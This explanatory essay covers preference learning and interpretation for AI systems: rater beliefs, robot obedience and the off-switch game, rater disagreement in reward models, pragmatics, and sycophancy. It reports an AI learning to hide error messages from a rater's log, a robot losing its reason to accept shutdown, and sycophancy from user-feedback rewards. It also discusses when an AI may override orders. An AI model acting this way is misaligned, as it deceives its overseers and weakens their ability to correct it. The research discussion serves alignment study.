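The AI in the mazes only had to consider two pictures of the task, one with gaps and one without. Outside a maze, an AI may not think of the right picture. If the reviewer believes the report is going to auditors, asking for nine pages is sensible. An AI that has only considered managers as readers will have to explain the request some other way, such as by a taste for long reports or a careless mistake. By Rane and colleagues' formula, the most an AI can lose by ignoring such differences grows with the size of the difference, and grows steeply when people plan far ahead.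 If a person values each step at 99% of the one before instead of 90%, the maximum loss is 110 times as high.

### Approval from people who can't see everything

A person's approval can be mistaken, just as her objections can, especially when the AI knows more than she does about what happened. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe an AI that installs software while a rater sees only a log of its work. After installing some graphics drivers, the AI can stop or try to install a second package, CUDA. If the attempt might fail, the AI can add a command that keeps any error message out of the log.

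If CUDA isn't in the log, the rater can't tell whether the AI stopped after the drivers or failed and hid the error. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that it hid an error, and she dislikes a hidden failure by 5 units more than an open one. The table shows each outcome's actual value to her and the value she will assign it after reading the log.

| What the AI did after installing the drivers | What the log shows about CUDA | Real value | Value as the rater sees it |
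|---|---|---|---|
| Installed CUDA | Success | 11 | 11 |
| Stopped | Nothing | 1 | −1 |
| Failed and left the error in the log | An error | −4 | −4 |
| Failed and hid the error | Nothing | −9 | −1 |

She will therefore rate the hidden failure above the open one, although it is the outcome she would like least. If a hidden error leaves her *r* units worse off than an open one, she will give the hidden failure the higher rating whenever she thinks the probability that an error was hidden is below 5/(5 + *r*), which is 50% in this example. If CUDA is likely enough to install to be worth trying, an AI trained on her ratings will learn to try it and hide any errors.

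Estimating β wouldn't help here, because her ratings are consistent and she chooses sensibly given what she can see. An AI that takes her ratings literally will learn that she likes logs without errors. It wrongly assumes that she is rating what happened, when she is rating what she believes happened.

Too much suspicion causes a different problem. In a second example, a successful installation normally leaves nothing in the log, and the rater doesn't like reading long logs. If she tends to assume that an empty log means the AI did nothing, the AI learns to produce a long one to prove that it did the work. Lang and colleagues prove that such training can go wrong in only these two ways when what happens fully determines what the rater sees. If her ratings favour behaviour that isn't best for her, and the best behaviour wouldn't have earned top ratings, then the AI must be making her overestimate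 its work more than she otherwise would, or giving up too much of what she wants to stop her underestimating it.

An AI could correct for this if it knew what the rater could see and what she would believe as a result. In four tests with a simulated rater, an AI trained in the usual way never learned the best behaviour, while one that allowed for the rater's beliefs learned it in three. The researchers attribute one of those successes to luck. In the fourth test, a successful installation looked the same to the rater whether or not the AI was ready to hide errors, so her ratings didn't contain enough information to show whether she valued the two cases differently.

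Lang and Forré (2025) develop this remedy further in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. In an early experiment they discuss, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and sometimes thought it was grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. If the AI knew that a rater believed the hand had grasped the ball, it could count her approval as approval of grasping. Lang and Forré show theoretically that an AI can recover a person's values this way if it knows her beliefs and those beliefs vary enough across the things she sees. Since nobody can list all of a rater's beliefs, they suggest that a large AI model might represent them well enough. But an AI that both supplies the rater's beliefs and interprets her ratings could explain away any rating it finds inconvenient. It should therefore test the beliefs it attributes to her, for instance by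 asking her whether the hand is holding the ball.

### When may an AI disobey?

An AI can follow an order even when it thinks the order is a mistake. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) examined what is lost through this obedience. In their model, a person gives a robot a series of orders, and the robot decides whether to follow each one. Both want what is best for the person. She knows what that is but sometimes gives the wrong order, while the robot has to infer it from her orders.

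If an AI's model of a person is correct, it can do at least as well by acting on the preferences it infers as by always obeying her, and better if she makes mistakes. For example, if a reviewer prefers short reports but asks for a long one by mistake 12% of the time, an AI that always obeys will send the wrong report 12% of the time. After enough orders, an AI that infers her preference will almost always send a short report, even when she asks for a long one.

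The result depends on the AI's being able to represent what she wants. Suppose it scores reports by adding up points for pages and charts, and has three to choose from:

- 2 pages and 1 chart
- 4 pages and 2 charts
- 6 pages and 3 charts

The middle report's score is always exactly halfway between the other two, so no way of assigning points can make it the single best. If the reviewer asks for it because she likes moderate length, the AI will treat her request as a mistake no matter how often she repeats it.

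In simulations, robots that were missing features disobeyed more than they should have, and sometimes did worse than if they had always obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features erred towards obedience and still did better than a robot that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving a robot too many features rather than too few. A wrong β does no harm in their model if the robot uses the weights that best fit the human's orders, because β only rescales those weights.

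They suggest a way for a robot to test whether it is missing features. It obeys the first few orders, ten in their simulation, and checks whether it would have chosen the same action if each order had been its only evidence. A robot that uses the best-fitting weights should nearly always have chosen the same action, since a single order is easy to fit. If it would often have chosen differently, its features probably can't express what she wants, and it should keep obeying. In the simulation, this test improved the results of robots with missing features and did no harm to the others.

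When Milli and colleagues' robot detects that it can't explain what a person does, it obeys her more. Bobu and colleagues' robot also detects this, but responds by learning less from her. An AI can do both. If it can't make sense of her order for the four-page report, it can send that report today without concluding anything about what she will want tomorrow.

The off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017, applies similar reasoning to shutdown. A robot can act, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide whether to switch it off. As Milli and colleagues summarise the result, the robot's obedience depends on how uncertain it is about what the person wants and how rational the person is.

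Suppose the action is worth 10 units to her if the robot is right about what she wants and −10 if it is wrong, and that switching off is worth nothing. The robot is 60% sure it is right. Acting is then worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average. If she always makes the right decision, waiting is worth 6, because she will stop the robot whenever it is wrong. If she makes the wrong decision 10% of the time, waiting is worth 5.4 − 0.4 = 5. With these values, waiting is better than acting when her chance of being wrong is lower than the robot's. A robot that is 99% sure should therefore wait only if she makes mistakes less than 1% of the time.

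The weakness is that the robot calculates its own chance of being wrong. Ryan Carey replied in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) that if programmers specify the possible rewards incorrectly, a robot can lose its reason to obey a shutdown command. If its model leaves out privacy, for instance, a robot may be 99% sure that its operator wants a set of records published, and take her order to stop as a slip. Carey argued that shutdown should rest on weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified part of the system works correctly, rather than on the robot's whole picture of what people want.

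An AI may follow its own reading over what a person says only if it has evidence, beyond her disagreement, that she is mistaken, and if its model allows that she may be right. She must also be more likely to be wrong than the AI is, judged by how often the AI has misread her before rather than by how confident it is now. The AI should ask her first when it can. For example, if she tells it to email a report and types an address that differs by one letter from the client's, the AI has good evidence of a slip. It has no such evidence if she asks for nine pages when it would have sent two, because her request conflicts only with its opinion of what she likes.

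## Disagreement among the people who rate AI outputs

An AI that doubts a reviewer's request can ask her about it. But a chatbot's reward model is trained on the pooled choices of many raters, usually without a record of who made each choice, so it can't distinguish one rater's tastes from another's. When raters disagree, the standard method treats the disagreement as error.

### One score for many people

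When several people rate the same pair of outputs, developers either keep only the majority's choice or treat every rating as a separate training example. The reward model takes the prompt and one output and gives the output a single score. Training adjusts the scores so that the noisy-rationality formula, with β set to 1, predicts the raters' choices as well as possible.

Suppose 100 reviewers compare a two-page report, A, with a nine-page report, B, and 60 choose A. The formula predicts a 60% chance of choosing A when A's score exceeds B's by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, so training settles on that gap.

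Two very different sets of reviewers could have produced this result. In the first, all 100 slightly prefer short reports but judge unreliably, so each picks A 60% of the time. In the second, 60 firmly prefer short reports, 40 firmly prefer long ones, and nobody makes a mistake. Both sets produce the same totals and therefore the same scores. But the formula assumes that all reviewers share the same scores, so it treats the 40 votes for B as mistakes even if they were considered judgements. A chatbot trained on the scores will then lean towards short reports for all 100 people.

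Keeping only the majority's choice makes this worse. The reward model then learns that output A beat output B, and no gap between their scores is large enough to fit that perfectly, so training keeps widening the gap. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) instead uses "soft labels", which give the share of raters who chose A. These labels record how divided the raters were, but not why they disagreed.

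A single score also leaves out how much people care. Suppose each of the 60 gains 1 unit from getting A, the short report, and each of the 40 gains 5 units from getting B, the long one. The average benefit is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 if everyone gets A and 0.4 × 5 = 2.0 if everyone gets B. The model ranks A first even though B does far more good on average.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less often. This spares the majority a small inconvenience but leaves poorer students without information they need to work out how to afford college.

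### How training adds up the votes

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rating but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity, her lapses of attention, or information that only she had. They prove that when there is hidden context, standard training ranks outputs by a voting rule called the Borda count. An output's Borda count is the share of comparisons it wins, averaged over all the outputs it could face. The proof assumes unlimited data, with every pair compared equally often.

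With only two reports, the Borda count agrees with the majority. Suppose there is also a twenty-page report, C, and that the 60 reviewers who like short reports rank the three A, B, C, while the 40 who like long ones rank them B, C, A.

| Report | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (2 pages) | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B (9 pages) | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
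| C (20 pages) | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B now comes first, although 60 of the 100 still prefer A to B and nobody has changed their mind. Whether the model scores A above B therefore depends partly on which other reports the developers happened to include.

The Borda count also gives people a reason to lie. If the 60 pretended to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would win. So a rating can be a strategic lie rather than an error or honest dissent, though a rater would need to know a lot about the other raters to benefit from lying.

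Pooling is harmless if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to the value of every output, because the learned ranking then matches the ranking by average benefit. This is roughly the case where everyone shares one taste but judges unreliably. But Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, however many there are. A reviewer who gains 5 units from B and one who gains a tenth of a unit both choose B, so their comparisons don't show the difference. It is also not obvious that a system should always follow the people who care most, since a small group with extreme preferences could then decide what everyone gets.

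### Asking each person twice

Showing each reviewer the same pair again will reveal whether a 60/40 split comes from random choices or from two groups with firm preferences, whereas more ratings of the same kind won't. If the choices are independent noise, the chance that someone gives the same answer both times is 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%. If there are two firm groups, it is 100%.

Real results would probably fall somewhere in between. If 76% of reviewers repeated their answer, one explanation would be that 64% prefer short reports, 36% prefer long ones, and each reviewer picks the kind they prefer 86% of the time. Correcting for slips would then reduce the minority only slightly, from the raw 40% to 36%.

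Reviewers may remember their first answer and repeat it, so the second showing should come some time later. A more serious limitation is that the test only measures whether a judgement is stable, and people can make the same mistake twice. Someone who never reads footnotes will miss the sales figure both times, and their judgement will look as stable as that of someone who values completeness.

In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many ratings of AI outputs reflect no preference at all. They draw on a long line of survey research, including a 1964 study in which people answered the same political questions at different times. On several issues, people's earlier and later answers were so weakly related that many respondents seemed to have no opinion.

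Ghafouri and colleagues found something similar in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies. One person saw the same polite reply to "Hello" three times and rated it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. The researchers examined 44 cases in which someone had given an identical exchange scores at least 15 points apart. They judged that 25 reflected no real preference, 14 a preference made up on the spot, four confusion about the task, and one a real but unsettled opinion. In one of the 14, a rater scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

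These proportions don't measure how common empty ratings are, because the researchers selected cases that were already inconsistent. Among all 683 pairs of identical or very similar exchanges rated by the same person, about 20% had scores that differed by 15 points or more. That is a lot of inconsistency, but far too little to dismiss disagreement between people as noise.

The study also shows that removing unstable raters can change the majority's verdict. In PluriHarms, a dataset of judgements about how harmful various requests are, dropping the most inconsistent raters changed the verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The less consistent half had rated requests about 13 points less harmful on average. This may be because careless answers drift towards the middle of the scale, or because people with permissive views find these cases harder to decide. In the second case, the filter removes some of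 those views along with the noise. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering produces better reward models.

Checking whether each rater's answers stay consistent over time can't detect misunderstandings. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Each will give the same answers next month, but their ratings will conflict even if they would agree about which reply is more informative.

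### What raters disagree about

Two public datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, contain several people's ratings of each pair of chatbot responses. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that raters disagreed about which response was better in 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's, leaving out pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. The researchers read samples of the disputed pairs and recorded the likely causes. A pair could have more than one cause, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

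| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| An unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for instance in poems | 14% | 22% |
| Level of technical difficulty | 10% | 10% |
| Which of two refusals was better | 20% | 0% |
| Whether a response was safe | 16% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

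Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from raters' individual preferences rather than from mistakes in rating. The last row covers responses containing errors that one rater may have missed, or may have noticed and thought unimportant, so even that row is not a count of rating mistakes.

The researchers worked out these causes by looking at the responses. They applied the principle of humanity by asking what could lead sensible people to differ over a pair. Their findings are good evidence that most disputes have an ordinary explanation other than carelessness, but weaker evidence that the explanation they gave is correct, because two responses can differ in length even when length wasn't what a rater cared about.

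Raters with the same tastes can also disagree when a request is unclear. One prompt asked the chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a kind of database. One response described itself as a server, and the other imitated the server's command line. Raters who chose differently may have agreed about what makes a good response but guessed differently about what the user wanted.

Raters also disagree because they weigh the same principles differently. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who feels tired and can't concentrate. A rater who cares most about referring people to experts will prefer a reply that sends the user to a doctor, while one who cares most about reducing anxiety may prefer a reply that suggests rest. The choice alone doesn't show which principle decided it. Buyl and colleagues also examined two datasets of safety ratings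 and found that raters frequently went against the principles arbitrarily, so one can respect dissent and still accept that some ratings are poorly considered.

A rating procedure can create conflict where there was none by making people choose a single best answer. A chatbot asked when Malaysia became independent could answer 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 Malaysian participants judged whether each answer was acceptable instead of choosing the best. Each of the 107 questions had three answers and three judges. On 79% of the questions, at least two answers were each acceptable to a majority, so keeping only the winner would have discarded at least one answer that most judges accepted.

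The 79% figure shows that people often find several answers acceptable, but not that their judgements followed stable cultural or regional views. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw, and if they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of the questions would have had two or more answers with majority support. The reasons participants wrote down are better evidence of stable cultural or regional views. Chua and colleagues found that discarded answers could reflect a coherent local or practical outlook.

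Standard reward models don't detect this disagreement. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the gap between a model's scores for two outputs was smaller when people disagreed about which was better. On a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1, the standard models scored between 0.40 and 0.49, so the gap was about as large for disputed pairs as for the rest.

### What a noise filter can detect

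Real mistakes can still do harm. Suppose 90% of careful raters would prefer one output to another, so that the correct gap is ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. If one rating in five, chosen at random, is recorded the wrong way round, the share falls to 74% and the gap to about 1.05. These random mistakes roughly halve the gap but don't change which output ranks higher. Mistakes that follow a pattern can reverse the ranking, for instance if raters regularly miss false claims in fluent answers.

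*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) also reports that reward models trained on a mix of pairs with opposite preferences tended to rely on superficial features such as text formatting. Models trained on clearer, verified preferences did substantially better on every benchmark tested.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, designed a filter that works while a reward model is being trained. It compares responses that are similar in meaning and leaves out those whose labels clash with the labels and scores of their neighbours. They tested it on three datasets after deliberately reversing some of the labels. With a fifth of the labels reversed, the filter cut the reward model's average squared error on a safety dataset from 0.089 to 0.057. The method outperformed every rival on average squared error. A chatbot trained with the filtered reward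 model also gave safe responses somewhat more often, and its score on one test rose from 0.727 to 0.745.

But the researchers knew that the labels they had reversed were wrong, which they didn't know about the labels they flagged in existing datasets. In HH-RLHF, for example, a large public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, they flagged 125,334 of 321,600 samples (38.97%) as potentially noisy.

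Pan and colleagues got this figure using Cleanlab, an open-source tool for finding mislabelled data. Cleanlab compares each label with the prediction of a model trained on other examples, and flags the label if the model gives a different label a high enough probability. They don't describe the model whose predictions they gave Cleanlab.

A flag of this kind means that a label is surprising given the text, but it doesn't show whether the rater made a mistake or disagreed with the majority. Suppose 90% of raters prefer short answers to a certain kind of question. A model trained on their labels will confidently predict that the short answer wins, so Cleanlab may flag labels that favor the long answer, whether the raters chose it by mistake or consistently prefer long answers. Distinguishing the two requires knowing who gave each label and what else that person chose, and the text doesn't contain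 this information.

Ratings in HH-RLHF can also conflict because raters were given different instructions. Anthropic asked for the more helpful response in one part of the dataset and the more harmless response in the other. A refusal to explain how to pick a lock could lose under the first instruction and win under the second, even if the raters made no mistakes and held the same views. Siththaranjan and colleagues measured this effect with a model that gives each response a range of scores. The text accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when they trained the model on the helpfulness ratings, 77% when they trained it on the harmlessness ratings, and only 53% when they combined the two. Some of the 38.97% may therefore come from mixing the two instructions, though Pan and colleagues don't break the flags down by cause.

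In another dataset, SHP, 47.77% of the labels were flagged. If every flagged label were wrong, only about 52% of the labels would be right, barely better than chance. It seems more likely that many of the flags mark something other than mistakes.

Pan and colleagues ran their main tests on datasets with few flags (1.4% to 6.1%) because they needed labels they could treat as true. Their results therefore support the filter where each response has one true score and the errors are scattered. They acknowledge that it may fail if errors consistently resemble a real preference. Assuming one true score also creates the opposite problem, because a real preference held by a minority will differ from its neighbours and look like an error.

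### Removing mistakes without removing dissent

The safest labels to remove are those that contradict the rater's own judgement. If a reviewer scores A at 8 and B at 5, then marks B as better, she has made a mistake, whatever her taste in reports. But many mistakes, such as overlooking a footnote, don't produce a contradiction, so they will stay in the data.

Developers can represent the remaining disagreement. In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), the reward model assigns a probability to each possible rating of a response instead of giving it a single score. The distribution can have two peaks, one for people who like the response and one for people who don't. The resulting models were 2.9 to 7.4% more accurate than earlier ones on standard benchmarks.

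Another approach is to trust some raters more than others. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, assume that each comparison has a hidden true preference. Their method guesses the true preference for every pair, estimates how often each rater reports it correctly, uses those estimates to improve the guesses, and repeats. It then gives more weight in training to pairs on which the reliable raters agree. They report better results than standard training, and giving less weight to a rater who clicks at random makes good sense.

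If six of ten raters always choose the shorter output and four always choose the longer, and the method starts from the majority's view, it will find that the six are always right and the four always wrong. It also estimates the direction of each rater's errors, so whenever one of the four chooses a long output, it will count that as evidence that the short one is better. This is the anti-rational explanation from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, applied to four people who made no mistakes. Because the method assigns the four no reliability, it excludes them when it measures agreement, which makes a 60/40 split look unanimous.

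Real groups agree about most things, which weakens the effect. If the four differ from the six on only one pair in five, their reliability is about 80%, and the majority's weighted share of a disputed pair rises from 60% to 65%. Huang and colleagues say that their "true preference" is a statistical summary and isn't meant to impose one correct answer. But a rater's reliability depends on how often she agrees with that summary. A better measure would be how often she gives the same answer when asked twice about the same pair.

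Models that learn a range of scores avoid ranking the raters. Zhang and colleagues trained such models to predict every rater's label. The models were modestly good at identifying disputed pairs, scoring between 0.58 and 0.65, while standard models had done slightly worse than guessing. Their best model also predicted raters' choices about as accurately as a standard model did.

Siththaranjan and colleagues used the range of scores to make a chatbot's reward model more cautious. They tested it on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A standard model trained on both halves of HH-RLHF preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. When they instead judged each answer by the bottom of its range, this dropped to 13%, while accuracy on ordinary questions about helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. This method gives great weight to whoever would object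 most, so it is better suited to handling dangerous requests than to deciding how long a report should be.

Scores can vary widely because judges with the same taste rate unreliably, or because the judges form two groups with firm but different preferences. Developers need repeated ratings to tell these cases apart. If they find firm groups and have recorded who belongs to each, they can fit separate scores and have the chatbot write short reports for the 60 and long ones for the 40. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that fitting a model to individuals makes sense only if their preferences are stable. Separate scores also don't settle whose preference should prevail when everyone must receive the same report.

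Developers can also ask raters for their reasons. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from HelpSteer2 in which a user writes "I have a flurk in my glooben!" In both responses, the model politely says it doesn't understand. The rater chose the longer response, writing that the shorter one seemed a little snarky and that its request to rephrase "in English" was dismissive. Someone who saw only the choice might conclude that the rater wanted more detail.

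Bell and colleagues used such reasons, together with people's general statements about how AI should behave, to write a list of principles for a chatbot. People preferred this list to one inferred from choices alone, but chatbots trained on the two lists performed about equally well on benchmarks. The general statements could account for some of the preference, so the comparison doesn't show how much the reasons contributed.

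Written reasons need interpreting too, and people may invent them after the fact. But developers can often use them to decide what to check. If one of the 40 reviewers who chose the long report writes that the short one leaves out the sales figure, someone can show her the footnote that contains it and ask her again. If another writes that his clients expect the full tables, he has seen what she missed and still disagrees with the majority, so his rating should stay in the data.

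## How AI assistants read instructions and claims

People seldom explain their reasons to an AI assistant, so it has to work out what they mean from a line or two of text. Suppose the reviewer asks, "Why did sales fall in March?" If she works for the northern branch, it is charitable to assume she means that branch's sales. It would be a different kind of charity to assume she is right that sales fell and start listing reasons.

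An assistant is charitable about meaning when it looks for a sensible request behind someone's words, and charitable about truth when it accepts what they say. Davidson's interpreter couldn't separate the two, because she had to assume that speakers were mostly right before she could find out what their words meant. An assistant that already knows English can be charitable about meaning and still check whether a claim is true. If a user asks why northern sales fell in March when they actually rose, the assistant should begin its answer by telling her so.

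The reviewer's question contains a false presupposition, because it takes for granted a fall that didn't happen. An assistant can easily let this pass, since she never stated it as a claim. But if the assistant lists reasons for the fall, however plausible, it will confirm her belief that there was one.

A false presupposition may also be a sign that the assistant has misunderstood. Suppose a user asks why a branch's sales fell, when its total sales rose but its online sales fell. She may have meant online sales, and the assistant can give her both figures. If it assumes she meant online sales just because that makes her right, and doesn't tell her, she may go on thinking that the total fell.

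### From words to what someone means

In 1975, the British philosopher Paul Grice explained how people communicate more than their words literally mean. He thought speakers usually cooperate by following a few maxims: give as much information as the listener needs and no more, say only what you have evidence for, be relevant, and be clear. When a remark seems to break a maxim, the listener looks for a further meaning that would make it cooperative. If a tutor's reference for a philosophy student mentions only his excellent English and regular attendance, the reader infers that he isn't much good at philosophy.

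An assistant needs the same kind of inference to follow simple instructions. In a version of its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave, OpenAI (2025) gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. Here are three ways to read the request:

| Reading | What the assistant does | Its basis for doing so |
|---|---|---|
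| Literal | Deletes every file, since an empty desktop is a clean one | The words alone |
| Intended | Sorts stray files into folders and deletes nothing | The words, and what she could expect a sensible listener to understand by them |
| Overextended | Sorts the files, then merges her old drafts and removes programs she rarely opens | Its own opinion of how she should organise her computer |

An assistant can use Grice's maxims to infer what a user means from what she literally says. If she asks it to clean up her desktop, she probably wants the files sorted. A cooperative speaker doesn't leave out the most important part of a request, so if she wanted every file gone, she would have said "delete". People also tend to keep files on the desktop because they are using them.

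Nothing in the user's words supports the further step of merging her drafts. For Grice, what a speaker means depends on which intentions she intends her listener to recognise. The user might be delighted if the assistant merged her drafts, but she wasn't trying to tell it to. An AI can therefore correctly predict what would please someone and still misunderstand what she meant.

The Rational Speech Act framework turns this kind of inference into a calculation. Suppose the reviewer says "Some of the figures are wrong", which is literally true even if all of them are wrong. The assistant starts by assuming it is equally likely that all the figures are wrong or that only some are, and imagines her choosing between the words "some" and "all".

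1. A listener who took words literally would give each possibility a 50% chance after hearing "some", and would be certain that all the figures were wrong after hearing "all".
2. A speaker chooses words in proportion to how well they would inform that listener. If all the figures are wrong, she says "some" with probability 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 1), or one third. If only some are wrong, she always says "some", because "all" would be false.
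3. The chance that only some are wrong, given that she said "some", is therefore 1 ÷ (1 + 1/3), or 75%.

The second step applies the noisy-rationality formula to words. A speaker who chose her words more carefully would have a higher reliability parameter, and the result would be closer to 100%. But the calculation assumes she has checked all the figures. If she had read only half the report and found mistakes there, she would say "some" either way, and the chance would stay at 50%.

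Gvoždiak (2025), in *Pragmatics beyond humans*, prefers this framework to Grice's maxims for studying language models because the maxims depend on assumptions about human speakers that don't suit a system built to predict text. That is a good reason not to assume that a chatbot follows the maxims in its own replies. The objection is weaker when the chatbot is interpreting a person, the kind of speaker Grice had in mind. But people may talk differently to machines. Gvoždiak describes a "context frustration" in which users supply more and more context while the system's understanding of it collapses. If the reviewer pastes in ten pages of emails just in case, an assistant that assumes she included only what is relevant will read too much into them.

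### A literal learner and a pragmatic one

Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, measured how much these inferences help. Pairs of people played a game in which one player steered a robot around a screen to collect coloured shapes. The other player, the teacher, was the only one who could see what each shape was worth, and sent chat messages after each round. After 104 pairs had played ten rounds each, the researchers built artificial learners to replace the first player and recruited 148 more people to teach one learner each.

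The literal learner identified any praise or blame in each message and what the message was about. It could learn to avoid yellow shapes from "I think Yellow is bad". But "pink circles" contains neither praise nor blame, so it gave the learner no reason to collect pink circles.

The pragmatic learner added two rules based on Grice's maxims. When it detected neither praise nor blame, it defaulted to praise, because teachers who are being brief often leave out "are good". It also lowered its estimate of every feature the teacher hadn't mentioned, on the assumption that she would mention whatever mattered.

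On average, the literal learner earned 34.7% of the highest possible score and the pragmatic learner 42.8%. Human learners earned 44.3%, though they had the advantage of seeing their score after each round. The two rules helped most with messages that described what to collect. When the researchers gave the learners only messages of this kind, drawn from the earlier games, the literal learner scored 40.6% and the pragmatic one 58.2%.

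This is good evidence for charity about meaning, but it doesn't test charity about truth. The teachers could see what the shapes were worth, so a learner had little reason to doubt them. The rule about unmentioned features also suits the game better than most conversations, where praising a report's tables doesn't imply a complaint about its charts.

### What developers ask of their models

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness to intent is the foundation. The reason, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, is that models increasingly need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address.

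*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the passage most relevant to charity. OpenAI doesn't want a model that follows instructions only literally or aims for immediate approval, because it will fail in situations its users didn't foresee. Nor does it want a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because such a model replaces people's judgement with its own. The model may consider how a user would respond to information she lacks, and may suggest that she would regret sending an angry email. But it shouldn't treat its prediction of what she will eventually decide as a decision she has already made, a practice Berlin objected to in politicians.

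Mowshowitz also summarises how the model should handle difficult instructions. When a request is ambiguous, the model should cover every likely meaning if it can, and otherwise ask for clarification or offer a safer alternative. If it seems that a user might not endorse her own request on reflection, the model should check with her. If she insists on something that seems foolish, it should warn her but let her decide, within the firm limits OpenAI sets to protect people.

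Anthropic gives similar advice in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. Claude should interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. For example, someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several, and someone who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want its content changed. Claude should ask when a request is ambiguous. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can say so but should try to fix it the user's way.

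Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. The contrast matters less for ordinary requests, where both companies want their models to look past the literal words but stop well short of making the decision for the user. The models may not always behave this way. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

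### Agreeing with what isn't true

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear, even when it is false. A sycophantic assistant would explain to the reviewer why sales fell in March, although they actually rose. Under the 2026 Spec, she can ask for an argument from a particular point of view, but the model shouldn't assume she wants one just because it thinks she would like to hear it.

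*SpecEval* (2025) notes that an April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o more sycophantic, contrary to the company's own specification. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, OpenAI said that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It added that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers and had probably made the problem worse.

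A calculation shows how a change in weights could have this effect. Suppose users with a false belief give a thumbs-up to 80% of answers that confirm it and 60% of answers that correct it. Training combines these ratings with an accuracy check that scores a true answer as 1 and a false one as 0. If the accuracy check has 30% of the weight, a correction scores 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72 and a confirmation scores 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, so the model learns to correct people. If the weight falls to 10%, a correction scores 0.64 and a confirmation 0.72, so the model learns to agree with them. With these ratings, the model learns to agree whenever the accuracy check has less than one sixth of the weight.

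The users in this example may approve of an answer because it matches their beliefs and so seems correct to them, even if they don't want flattery. Training that rewards their approval is charitable about those beliefs, because it treats them as true.

A user's approval is better evidence that an assistant has succeeded when the user can check the result. *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks it is risky to use thumbs-up data at all. That seems too cautious for a request such as "make this table fit on one page", but his point is much stronger when users ask about something they can't check.

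OpenAI had no evaluations that specifically tracked sycophancy when it decided to release the update, although its specification discouraged the behaviour. Developers can test for it by asking the same question with and without the user's opinion. Suppose sales rose, and a model says so 98% of the time when a user asks neutrally but only 80% of the time when she assumes they fell. Her stated belief then accounts for the 18-point difference, because the model usually gets the answer right without it.

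Some deference is reasonable, though. If the reviewer has this morning's sales records and the assistant has last week's, her claim is good evidence, and the assistant should become less sure of its own figure. The test works best when the user's opinion adds no information, for example when the assistant has the complete records and she is relying on memory.

### Answering a different request

An assistant can also be too quick to assume that people don't mean what they say. Suppose the reviewer pastes in a customer's letter and writes, "Shorten this, but leave the spelling mistakes in." She wants readers to see how the customer wrote. If the assistant shortens the letter but also corrects the spelling without telling her, it has replaced her request with a more common one.

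The assistant may reason that nearly everyone wants spelling mistakes corrected. But explicit words should usually outweigh a general expectation like this, because people seldom say such things by accident. Suppose 95% of users want mistakes corrected, and only one in 1,000 of them would nevertheless write "leave the spelling mistakes in". Among the other 5%, 90% would write it. The chance that a user who writes these words wants the mistakes corrected is

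(0.95 × 0.001) ÷ (0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.9) ≈ 0.02.

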